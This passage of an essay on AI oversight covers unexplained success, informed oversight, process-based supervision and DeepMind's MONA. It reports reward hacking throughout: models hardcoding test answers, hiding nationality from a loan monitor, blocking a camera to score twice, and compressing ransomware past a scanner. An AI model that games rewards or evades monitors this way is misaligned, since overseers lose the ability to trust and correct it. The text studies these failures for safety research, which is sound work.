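Unexplained success is also worrying for a reason that doesn't depend on selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, asks us to imagine showing the exact blueprint of an air conditioner to people in the tenth century. They wouldn't expect it to cool a house until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The entry *strong uncontainability* uses this example to introduce agents that can think of strategies in areas of cause and effect that we can't currently model. We could read every detail of such a strategy and still not expect it to work.

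Suppose a tenth-century inspector has to judge whether the machine is safe. She can look for sharp edges, watch for smoke, and check that it won't topple over. She has no reason to worry about touching a bare wire with wet hands. When the room gets cold and she can't explain why, she learns that the machine works through something she doesn't know about. She relied on the same incomplete knowledge to decide which dangers to check for, so she should trust her inspection less.

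An engineer who can't explain the pump schedule may still know every relevant fact about pumps, prices and water, but not see which combination produces the saving. She can test this by simulating the schedule with the same model she used to check its safety. If the simulated bill falls by 8 percent, as the real one did, her model probably contains whatever causes the saving, even though she can't say what it is. If the simulated bill falls by only 3 percent, something outside the model causes the rest, and she should find it before trusting other conclusions from that model.

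When Bird and Layzell simulated their evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate, so the simulation was missing something. For a circuit that relied on the oscilloscope, the simulation worked when they represented the oscilloscope as a resistance, which confirmed the oscilloscope's role.

This test can miss problems because two errors in the model could cancel out, and a side effect that doesn't affect the bill won't show up as a discrepancy. A full explanation of success can miss such side effects too. Refrigeration engineers knew why their machines cooled, and filled many of them with chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

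### Checks that make the reason irrelevant

If a safety check covers everything that could go wrong, it shouldn't matter why the method succeeds. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, describes how an overseer could be confident in an AI system on this basis. She would know what the system is going to do in enough detail that her knowledge "screens off" every other worry about it. For example, if the system only outputs plans, she might have reviewed the plan and be confident that it will work.

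One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the question. In this case,

P(harm | passed the check, selected for unknown reasons) = P(harm | passed the check).

The equation holds if the check is both sound and complete, because both probabilities are then zero. The check is *sound* if no method that passes ever breaks the limits, and *complete*, as used here, if the limits cover every harm the overseer cares about. A machine-checked mathematical proof comes close to meeting both conditions, however many times the AI system failed before finding one that passed.

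Most checks miss some failures, and selecting for high scores can raise the risk that remains after a check. Suppose the engineers add a test for surges that catches 99 percent of the schedules that cause them and passes all the others. Among all 10,000 schedules, it would miss 2 of the 200 bad ones, so about 0.02 percent of the schedules that pass would cause surges. Among the top scorers, it would miss 1 of the 100 bad ones and pass the 98 good ones, so about 1 percent of those that pass would cause surges, roughly fifty times the rate without selection. The test still cuts the risk for top scorers from 51 percent to 1 percent, so a good check is very useful even when it doesn't fully screen off the reason for success.

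This assumes that the test is as accurate for top scorers as for other schedules. If the engineers also use the test to choose which schedules the AI system learns from, training will favour any unsafe schedules that pass it, and the 99 percent figure may no longer apply. Similarly, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers who monitor an AI system during training may not want to use the monitor's output as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

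Selection can also make the proof about the water level less reliable. The proof is valid for every possible schedule, but selection can favour schedules that make a premise false. The proof assumes that no more than 240 cubic metres leave the tank in an hour. If a surge bursts a main, far more water may leave, and the level can fall below 1 metre even with the pumps on. Suppose one surge-causing schedule in ten eventually bursts a main. The chance that the proposed schedule does so is 0.2 percent if the engineers choose it at random, and about 5 percent if they choose a top scorer.

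An engineer can deal with much of this without explaining the savings. She can check whether a schedule could make each premise false. No schedule can change how much people drink on a hot day, so selection doesn't affect that part of the estimate. But a schedule can burst pipes and wear out pumps. If she installs a device that prevents two pumps from starting together, no schedule can cause a surge that way. The proof about the water level is then as good for the AI's schedule as for any other, at least with respect to surges.

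Soares thinks reviewing outputs is hopeless for the plans that interest him most, which would have to be powerful enough to end the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe. First, he argues, people can't reliably judge what such a plan would do. If it included a long DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a tiny protein factory, a reviewer would find it hard to confirm that the sequence does exactly that and nothing else. Second, the real plan would be "less like a story and more like a tree." It might be to build a laboratory, run some experiments, and then decide what to make. A reviewer who approved it would have to trust the system to make the later decisions.

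The objection about trees mainly applies to reviewers who read a plan once, in advance. The tank guard avoids it by checking the water level every hour, but this works because the guard only has to prevent too much or too little water. A guard for the laboratory would have to recognise a dangerous experiment, which again requires judging the DNA sequence.

### Sharing what the AI knows

If the AI system knows that its schedule exploits the meter, the engineers would like to know it too. Christiano's discussion with Dai began with this problem, which he calls *informed oversight*. He describes it as the ability to work out everything an agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Shah and colleagues base their approach to misalignment on the same principle, and define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm its developers didn't intend. They say an overseer can rule this out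 if she knows everything the system knew when it produced an output and always endorses outputs correctly on that basis.

In this argument, "know" has a very broad meaning. It covers everything contained in the system, including habits from training that the system can't put into words but that can affect what it does, as an unconscious bias can in a person. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks what the main side effects are. The system either answers honestly or decides to hide them, and a decision to hide them would appear somewhere in its internal processing.

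An overseer who had all this information would often also gain success understanding. She would find the meter's fault among the reasons for the schedule if the system had represented the fault. Getting the information is the hard part. The wiki entry *informed oversight* describes a version in which one agent judges another and sees its thought processes as well as its action. The judge can use all the other agent's information, but only if it understands something about how that agent's mind works. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. They don't know whether informed oversight will be effective in practice.

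Even perfect informed oversight would leave a gap, because an AI system can cause harm that it doesn't foresee. The evolved radio is an extreme example, since the search that produced it used no information about radio. An overseer who read every stored design would have found only lists of switch settings, with no sign that the signals came from other machines in the room. Shah and colleagues' example is a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. The cause of the harm lies outside the system, so nobody could find it by inspecting the system.

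They class such cases as mistakes and recommend different protections. Developers can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions would be disastrous, put a shield in front of it, as Google did for its data centres, or deploy it in stages of increasing importance. They expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. But they consider such harm most plausible in two settings, and one is scientific research that leads to new technologies, where people are also most likely to meet methods they can't explain.

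In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the alignment writer johnswentworth (2022) believes that the gap is large. In his discussion with readers, he argues that overseers don't know which questions to ask. They might ask an AI system whether they will be happy with the outcome of its plan, but the plan could have effects that would make them unhappy if they noticed them, and that they never will notice. The system needn't plan to deceive them about those effects, because it has no reason to think about the overseers' reaction.

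Buck, one of the readers, thinks this is unlikely for the most serious dangers. People will be watching for signs that an AI system is gaining power over them, so a system that succeeds has probably thought about how to avoid being noticed. They can also keep asking it whether they are about to lose control, and if it answers such an easy question falsely, it's probably lying. His argument seems right where people know what they fear and keep looking for it, but it helps much less with surges in a water main, which nobody at the waterworks is looking for.

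Another reader, leogao, distinguishes between harm the system intends, harm it foresees but doesn't care about, and harm it doesn't foresee. Informed oversight could expose intended or foreseen harm. Unforeseen harm ranges from harm the system could have predicted if it had been more careful to harm that no amount of effort would have revealed.

A third reader, Donald Hobson, expects a very intelligent AI to track every consequence that might be important. johnswentworth replies, "Lazy data structures," which refers to programs that calculate a value only when something needs it. The AI system at the waterworks might have all the data on pumps, pressure and the age of the mains, but never calculate what a surge would do, because the answer makes no difference to the bill. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would have the same data, but not the result of that calculation.

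She could give someone a reason to do it. William_S, another participant, suggests rewarding an AI system for writing a critique that makes people think they would be unhappy with the proposed action. Such a system would have a reason to look for damage to the pipes, even if the engineers hadn't thought of surges. He recognises that it might also write convincing critiques of good plans, in which case people would need a further debate or evaluation to judge the critique. For the water main, the engineers could check the critique with a pressure gauge.

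## What myopic and process-based training ask the overseer to understand

So far the engineers have been judging schedules that an AI system found by searching for a low bill. They could also change what the system is trained to look for. If training never rewards savings achieved in ways nobody foresaw, it gives the system no incentive to find them, and the selection argument is much weaker. Several researchers have proposed training AI systems on people's judgments of each action instead of on results. The proposals differ in how much the person making those judgments has to understand.

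### An agent that follows its overseer's ratings

In 2014 Paul Christiano imagined an AI agent, Arthur, that works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent *approval-directed*. A goal-directed agent instead picks the action it expects to bring about a particular result. At chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think strongest, rather than the strongest move it can find.

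Arthur therefore does something only if it looks good to both of them, and the quality of its decisions can't exceed the weaker of the two abilities. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

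Hugh has to be able to compare actions by their likely consequences, and it helps if he knows what Arthur is uncertain about. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1 percent and believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could prevent this by rating a fatal crossing −1,000 and a needless detour 0.9, which would lower the expected rating of crossing to about −9. But he will only think to do this if he realises Arthur is unsure about the bridge.

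Hugh doesn't need to be able to explain his ratings. An experienced pump operator who can tell at a glance which schedules will work could do his job, provided her judgment is reliable for the schedules the AI system actually considers. She needs to predict whether a schedule will succeed, and she won't be able to do that for one that works for reasons she can't grasp.

Christiano acknowledged the drawback in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He imagined an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. Always refusing would lose the benefits he pointed out to Dai, so he hopes stronger overseers will find fewer arguments inscrutable.

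### Tasks divided into parts that people understand

Ought wants to divide a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, and to supervise each one directly rather than only rate finished proposals.

One of its examples is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She specifies her question and searches for studies. She checks whether each study addresses her question, has participants like her, is a randomised trial or a summary of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, she broadens the question and searches again. An AI system could do all of this, and a person could check any one part without redoing the others. She can trust the answer because she knows what each part contributes, even if nobody ever finds out whether the iron helped her. Ought considers this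 a major advantage for questions such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, where the outcome comes too late to train on.

A system can have separate parts and still fail Ought's test. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, contains three neural networks. One turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state, and the third predicts how good a position is and which move to play. Training adjusts all three together to earn more reward, so the internal states needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the system appears to have its own model of the game. To avoid this, designers have to train each part on its own job.

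At the waterworks, one part could forecast the town's demand, another could look up the tariff, and a third could calculate what each possible schedule would cost. The forecaster might be a small neural network whose workings nobody can follow, since the engineers would know its purpose and could check its forecasts. Ought wants to limit how much computation people can't trace and how much stored information they can't interpret, because little can be hidden in a part that has little room to compute.

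This is success understanding of each part, plus an understanding of how the parts combine. Ought also explicitly refuses improvements that lack an explanation. It imagines a system in which one component suggests changing some numerical settings only because the results get better, and another component rejects the change because nobody could then say what the altered part was for. This rule would exclude the change even if it were harmless, along with every other method that is contained but unexplained.

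One reader of Ought's proposal asked why the people running such a system would keep the rule when they could get better results by dropping it. Ought expects this pressure too, and hopes it will weaken as process-based systems improve. Another reader doubted that a program with thousands of understandable lines is easier to predict than a system trained to produce a known outcome. That worry is fair, because an engineer might understand every part of a large design and still not foresee how the parts will behave together.

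### Sealed thinking and audited proposals

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, discusses a version of process-based supervision in which nearly all the computation can stay opaque. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out the details after a long exchange with Karnofsky.

In Byrnes's example, somebody asks an AI system to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The system works for a while and prints a first step, such as a list of the known technical approaches and what their parts cost, then works some more and prints the next step. Byrnes at first thought the idea was that people could read the steps to know what the system was doing. He objected that each printed step results from a computation nobody can see.

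In Karnofsky's version, the system may work for five hours in ways that nobody can follow and then propose sending a certain email, as long as it is sealed off from the world during those hours. It can use a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out or talk to anyone. Every so often, people freeze the system after it proposes a step but before anyone carries it out. Auditors judge how sensible the step looks, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives. Training then adjusts only the computation that led from the previous step to this one.

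Training therefore never strengthens a habit because of its results in the world. Suppose the system's emails happen to flatter a supplier, who then does it favours, and the project goes better. Ordinary training might teach the system to manipulate people more and more skilfully without anyone noticing. In Karnofsky's version, the favours can't affect the audit because they arrive after it. Byrnes agrees that this solves the intended problem.

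The auditors need to know a lot about a proposal, though not how the system arrived at it. Byrnes imagines a system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The email is obviously harmless. But to teach the system to make useful proposals, an auditor has to favour this email over perhaps a million similar ones that wouldn't advance the design, so she has to know why the tempering temperature matters here. She needs success understanding of the step and its place in the project. If she graded steps only for harm, she would train the system to propose harmless steps, many of them pointless.

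### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the idea a mathematical form and tested it, calling it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, has confirmed that it is the same idea Byrnes described.

Let sᵢ be the state of the world at step i, and let r(sᵢ, a) be the reward for taking action a in that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

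r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where E is the average over what might happen, the sum runs to the last step of the task, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Myopic training* doesn't reinforce an action for anything that happens after a short fixed horizon. In its purest form it sets γ to 0, which leaves only

r(sᵢ, a).

A system trained like this has no reason to make any investment that pays off later. MONA therefore adds a term for the future, and favours the action that maximises

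rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *non-myopic approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. She has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the two pumps at the waterworks have separate timers, which never start them together. Tonight the AI system can keep to the old schedule, fill the tank using cheap power, or pay 10 euros to put both pumps on one timer. With one timer, the pumps will start together tomorrow, which will make the faulty meter read too low and the bill seem 150 euros smaller. The rewards below are in euros saved, with γ equal to 1.

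| Action tonight | Reward tonight | Reward tomorrow | Ordinary total | Engineer's forecast of the benefit | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the tank | −40 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Put both pumps on one timer | −10 | 150 | 140 | 0 | −10 |

Ordinary training favours the shared timer. Purely myopic training favours the old schedule, the only action that costs nothing tonight. MONA favours filling the tank, because the engineer can see it will save money tomorrow. Her forecast for filling the tank is 10 euros too low, but the error does no harm.

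The engineer only had to see no benefit in a shared timer for MONA to reject it, so she didn't have to detect the trick with the meter. But MONA would also reject the timer if the saving of 150 euros were real and came from something that nobody at the waterworks had thought of, because every figure in the last row would be the same.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what training gives an agent a reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the current state and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has one on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. The proof is that later rewards don't appear in the quantity the MONA agent maximises, so controlling them wouldn't raise its score.

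The theorem leaves the agent with a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater too optimistic about an action. It also describes only what training rewards, and a trained system might still pursue something its training never rewarded.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. On each task, both methods used the same feedback, but ordinary training also reinforced early actions for rewards that came later.

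The coding and loan tasks described earlier used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model that Google released in 2024. In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests, and its program earned a reward for each one it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini already wrote code well, so to leave room for improvement in training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

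Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured score, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA models also tried writing easy tests during training. This never became a habit, because an easy test earned no more than a demanding one when the model wrote it, and MONA didn't credit the test-writing step for the points that came later.

In the loan task, the researchers designed the applications so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent of the time. A model that ignored nationality, as the rule required, could therefore get about 70 percent right. MONA's models scored roughly that, while the ordinary models scored higher. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 under both methods. The researchers then changed each applicant's nationality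 and kept everything else the same, including which decision counted as right. The ordinary models did much worse, which showed that their decisions depended on nationality, while MONA's did about as well as before.

These results are good evidence for the myopic half of MONA. They are weaker evidence about approval, because neither first-step reward was really a forecast. In the coding task, the designers already knew that correct tests help in writing a program, and built that knowledge into the score. In the loan task, the first-step reward was a penalty for breaking a rule and did nothing to encourage a useful summary. Both tasks also had only two steps.

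The third task was longer but much simpler. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't put a box in the hole, so the second box is worth up to a hundred extra steps.

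The researchers calculated the best behaviour exactly instead of training a language model. They based the approval on how valuable each state is to an agent that behaves as intended. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone, whereas with a long horizon it blocked the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed a similar contrast in the released results for a neural-network version.

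The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With more errors, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, and when it looked too far ahead, it used the trick again. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without any cheating. But an overseer would find it hard to choose that horizon in practice, because the researchers found it by seeing where the cheating began, and MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't see that. Whoever supplied the approval in this task also already knew how to do the task properly.

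### Why the overseer must foresee success

MONA rewards an action because the overseer can foresee that it will help. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the light by helping people recognise bad behaviour in more situations, while MONA tries to keep the agent inside the area already lit. MONA relies on success understanding to make the agent safer, so it gives up methods like Move 37.

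The MONA paper illustrates the benefit with an agent that learns to earn money using a computer. Suppose the agent discovers that it can email people ransomware, malicious software that locks their files until they pay, but a scanner catches the code in its outgoing messages. If ordinary training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would learn this only if an overseer thought that compressing the code was a useful step. She probably wouldn't, even if it had never occurred to her that compression could hide anything. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

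In the surge example, MONA brings the ratio s/t closer to 1. A schedule no longer gains an advantage by reaching a high score through an unforeseen sequence of steps, so training stops favouring schedules that crack water mains to reach a high score. The risk should fall from 51 percent towards the 2 percent for schedules in general.

It won't necessarily fall below that, because an overseer can know why a step works and still overlook the harm it does. The engineer who approves of filling the tank when power is cheap may not think about how long the water will stand there. The manager's plan to switch the pumps off every evening had the same kind of flaw. MONA removes one cause of harm, but the overseer still has to check her constraints and look for side effects.

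MONA also leaves more room for novelty than training an agent to copy people would. People can often recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of, and the agent can explain its plan before the overseer rates it. If an AI system had pointed out that pumping into a nearly empty tank takes less power, the engineer could have confirmed it with a short calculation and approved. She will turn down a plan only if she still can't see its advantage after the explanation.

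### Tricks that fit into one step

MONA can't prevent *single-step reward hacking*, in which one bad action earns a high reward immediately. If both pumps already shared a timer, switching them on would immediately produce a false saving, and training would reinforce that action. In some runs of the coding task, the model wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is another example.

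Farquhar and colleagues reply that one action is usually easier to judge than a long series, and usually does less damage. They advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. The tank guard worked in a similar way, since the level could move by only half a metre between checks. But Farquhar and colleagues call their argument pragmatic, and don't know how short a step would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

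Shorter steps also make the forecast harder. An engineer can estimate what a week's schedule will save, but can hardly estimate what a single pump start contributes to the month's bill. Although the overseer can more easily see that a shorter step is harmless, its purpose is harder to see.

An agent can also exploit the overseer's judgment by proposing steps that look better than they are. Byrnes accepts that audits would encourage this. Karnofsky answers that a habit of overselling proposals is unlikely to lead to a disaster in which people lose control of AI, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

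### How much ability is lost

Byrnes doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish anything important. He compares it to an employee who sincerely believes, whenever she is about to send an email, that the world will end when she presses the button, and that her boss will then judge whether the email looked like a good idea. She cares only about how the email looks, while even a lazy employee cares whether someone will reply.

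The boss can't make up for that without knowing the project as well as the employee does. If she has spent months working on the aeroplane, she has learned things about it that the boss hasn't, and the best next step may depend on them. An audit could recover that knowledge only by repeating much of her work.

Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the lidar system reports being unsure how to calculate the legal intensity of certain laser pulses and requests the official safety standard, which costs $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system really is unsure. The auditors can tell whether they would be unsure themselves, but the system's uncertainty may differ from theirs, and it has learned to report whatever scores well in an audit.

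When a reader asked whether MONA would produce computer-using agents that please their overseers but get nothing done, Shah gave a partial answer. He imagined an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu by mistake, and an inattentive overseer who approves the click. At the next step, the overseer can see where the agent is and will approve of going back. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click before rating it, which he thinks is mostly safe and would prevent many silly errors. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but it should still book the table.

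This is convincing for restaurant bookings, where any overseer knows what progress looks like, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about the aeroplane. The published experiments don't answer it either, because their designers knew what a good first step was. But Byrnes thinks the loss may be zero or even negative for present systems, which aren't very good at working things out for themselves. He also assumes that very capable AI will learn mainly by a kind of reinforcement learning, and says his conclusions may not carry over to language models.

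Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In January 2025 they advised developers not to use it on then-current systems, and to watch more closely for reward hacking instead. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Shah said after publication that the core team had moved on to other work, and that he hoped others would test the method on more realistic tasks.

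### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without any clear gain in safety. To train AlphaGo, its designers needed only a simple rule for deciding who had won. If they had needed to judge the merit of each move in advance, he thinks, the program would have taken years or decades longer. It is also easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent.

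As for safety, Ngo points out that any approval can be rewritten as an ordinary reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available afterwards. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. If the designers set the reward to

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

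then the value of each action works out at exactly M(s, a). An agent that looks far ahead and maximises R will therefore behave just like a myopic agent that maximises M. If one benefits from making a dangerous long-term plan, so does the other.

Shah accepts that the two kinds of training can be mathematically equivalent, but thinks the same human error can affect them very differently. Suppose the engineer overrates one bad action by 100 points, and the action is possible only in some unusual state. A myopic agent will take the action if it happens to be in that state. With the same mistake in an ordinary reward, the agent also has a reason to steer towards that state from wherever it is. Ngo's formula avoids this by subtracting 100γ from the reward for any action that leads there, but nobody writing a reward directly would think to do that.

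Ngo concedes something similar about agents that interfere with their own reward signal. He replies that an agent is very unlikely to discover such interference by accident, so one that does it must already have intended to, and by then the harm is done. The loan experiment is some evidence against this, because the model learned to get information about nationality past the monitor through ordinary trial and error, without anyone suggesting it. But Ngo had in mind interference like an agent rewriting the software that trains it, which is very different from what this model did.

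Ngo argues that a good forecast can mislead the overseer. Suppose an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by how much it will contribute to a bestseller. The system plans a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph properly, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the novel, including the propaganda. The predicted propaganda sways her, and she rates the paragraph slightly higher. If her predictions are too vague to sway her, Ngo argues, they will also be too vague to train a system to do difficult work. For example, an engineer supervising the construction of a rocket would have to foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

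This objection seems right for rockets, where the value of a step can depend on the exact details of later ones, but it is much less worrying for the tank. The engineer can approve of filling the tank tonight because power will be expensive tomorrow, without having to predict when each pump will start. Shah adds that people judge many actions by habits and rules of thumb, not by predicting the consequences. He also expects the overseer to be more capable than the agent, because she will have AI systems to help her. So how strong Ngo's objection is depends on how detailed the overseer's success understanding has to be, which varies greatly between tasks.

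### Goals that training did not intend

Ngo and Shah agree that myopic training may produce a system that thinks beyond the next step, and Byrnes explains how. A system that has to predict what auditors will approve of will find it useful to predict the future, because the auditors care about the future. It may then come to want some of the outcomes it predicts. Training will strengthen those wants as long as they lead to proposals that the auditors like. If the system then meets a situation unlike any in training, where it no longer wants what the auditors want, a low rating may come too late. AI researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

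Karnofsky thinks such a failure is possible but noticeably less likely than one where training directly rewards pursuing unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say only that MONA removes the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. Their experiments can't show which side is right, because the tasks were far too short and simple for a system to develop long-term aims and act on them.

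Success understanding of the proposals wouldn't protect the overseer here. Even if she knew exactly why each of a thousand proposals was a good idea, a system with aims of its own could have made all of them. To tell whether the system had such aims, she would have to learn something about the system itself.

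## Whether approval can reward contained but unexplained methods

Suppose the waterworks engineer can show that a pump schedule will keep the tank within its limits and the water fresh, but can't see why it would save money. If she trains the AI system with MONA and honestly forecasts no saving, the schedule gets no approval, even if it would have worked well. But MONA allows some choice in how she makes the forecast. She could ask people who know more, try the schedule in a simulator, or even wait to see the bill.

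Farquhar and colleagues arrange these choices by *outcome dependence*, the degree to which a reward depends on the action's actual results. They expect more outcome dependence to raise measured rewards and reduce safety, because training can then find strategies that are harder for people to understand.

### Six ways to set the approval

They describe six ways to set the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

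| How the engineer sets the approval | Can the unexplained schedule earn it? | What the safety claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| She works out how she would finish the job, and asks whether the action helps | Only if it happens to suit her plan | Her own plan |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | No, until somebody explains it to her | Her seeing why the action helps |
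| She asks a more powerful predictor | Yes, if the predictor expects it to work | The predictor sharing her aims |
| She finishes the job herself in a simulator and uses the score | Yes, if it leaves her better placed | The AI being unable to steer her |
| The AI finishes the job in a simulator | Yes, if it works there | Whatever tricks the simulator leaves out, and a separate safety check |
| She waits for the real result | Yes | A separate safety check alone |

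If the engineer judges every action by her own plan, the AI can only help her do what she would have done anyway. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too restrictive, since people can often judge plans they couldn't have invented or carried out. They expect that judging an action by its predicted usefulness will often be the right approach. If the AI explains its action first, and the explanation is true and the engineer understands it, the schedule is no longer unexplained. But she may also believe a false explanation, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

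A more powerful predictor could be a research team or a prediction market in which people bet on next month's bill. Traders might correctly bet that the unexplained schedule will lower the bill, so the schedule would earn approval even though the engineer still didn't know why it worked. But traders make money by predicting the metered bill. A trader who knew that the meter under-records when two pumps start together would bet on schedules that start them together, and the engineer would reward those schedules. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example from the loan task, where traders might notice a hidden clue to an applicant's nationality and predict a high score without mentioning the clue.

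When the engineer finishes the job herself, an unexplained action can earn approval by leaving her in a better position. DeepMind could have judged Move 37 this way by having strong players finish the game many times from the position after it, and many times from the positions after more ordinary moves. The move would have earned approval if the players had won more often after it, even if none of them knew why it helped, but not if only AlphaGo could have followed it up properly.

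Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval of this kind. Let V(s) be the total reward that somebody can expect to collect from state s onwards. If the approval for each action is exactly what an expert would go on to collect after it, then in every state

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s).

The agent can always copy the expert's next action, and it chooses a different one only if that action's immediate reward plus the rewards the expert would go on to collect would be higher. The other result is that if the approval equals the reward the best possible player would go on to collect, the agent plays as well as possible. So MONA's mathematics allows Move 37, which is out of reach only because no overseer could have supplied that approval. Both results concern measured reward, though, so a hack that the expert would unwittingly complete counts as an improvement.

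If the AI finishes the job in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as under ordinary reinforcement learning. A less faithful simulator removes some of them. For example, if the simulator calculates electricity costs from the pumps' true power use, training can't teach the AI to exploit the faulty meter. Farquhar and colleagues say that using a simulator this way gives up most of MONA's benefits, and that developers could just as well use ordinary training inside the simulator. If the engineer instead waits for the real result and does the usual calculations, she has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

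### A frozen model that could still be steered

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the outcome-dependent options in the loan task. As before, the model in training summarized each application. They then gave the summary to a *frozen* model, one that doesn't change during training, which accepted or rejected the applicant. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

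Reward hacking returned even though the approval came from a frozen model that was not rewarded for it. This setup looks safer than ordinary training because the model in training can't agree on a private code with a reader that never learns, but the frozen model still responded to tone. The model in training learned to vary the sentiment of its summaries by nationality, and that sentiment affected the frozen model's decisions. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, they found that it was again influencing the decisions.

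A further test shows how much of the original trick needed a trained reader. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries from their main experiment to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and calculated

(trained model's reward − frozen model's reward) / trained model's reward.

This measures how much of the reward depends on the trained model making the decision itself. Under ordinary training it started low, so the early summaries would have misled almost any reader. It rose later, as the model learned to read its own hints better than the frozen copy could. Freezing the decision-maker would prevent this later refinement but not the misleading early summaries.

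The figure for MONA was also high, at about 50 percent, but its summaries were neutral, so the score depended on the trained model having learned to make good decisions from them.

The engineer might do no better than the frozen model if she finished the pumping job herself. If the AI sets the display to show both pumps on one timer and she accepts the setting without thinking, she completes the meter trick. The approval will then teach the AI to set up the trick again.

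### Approval from a trained judge

No engineer can rate millions of actions, so developers would probably train another model to predict the ratings. Heath tried this in a March 2026 preprint, using the small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to score twice.

He started from the MONA researchers' released results and did not retrain the agents. Under ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5 percent of the time and did the job as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it never used the trick and did the job as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

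Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple statistical models trained on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never used the trick, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and failed the rest of the time.

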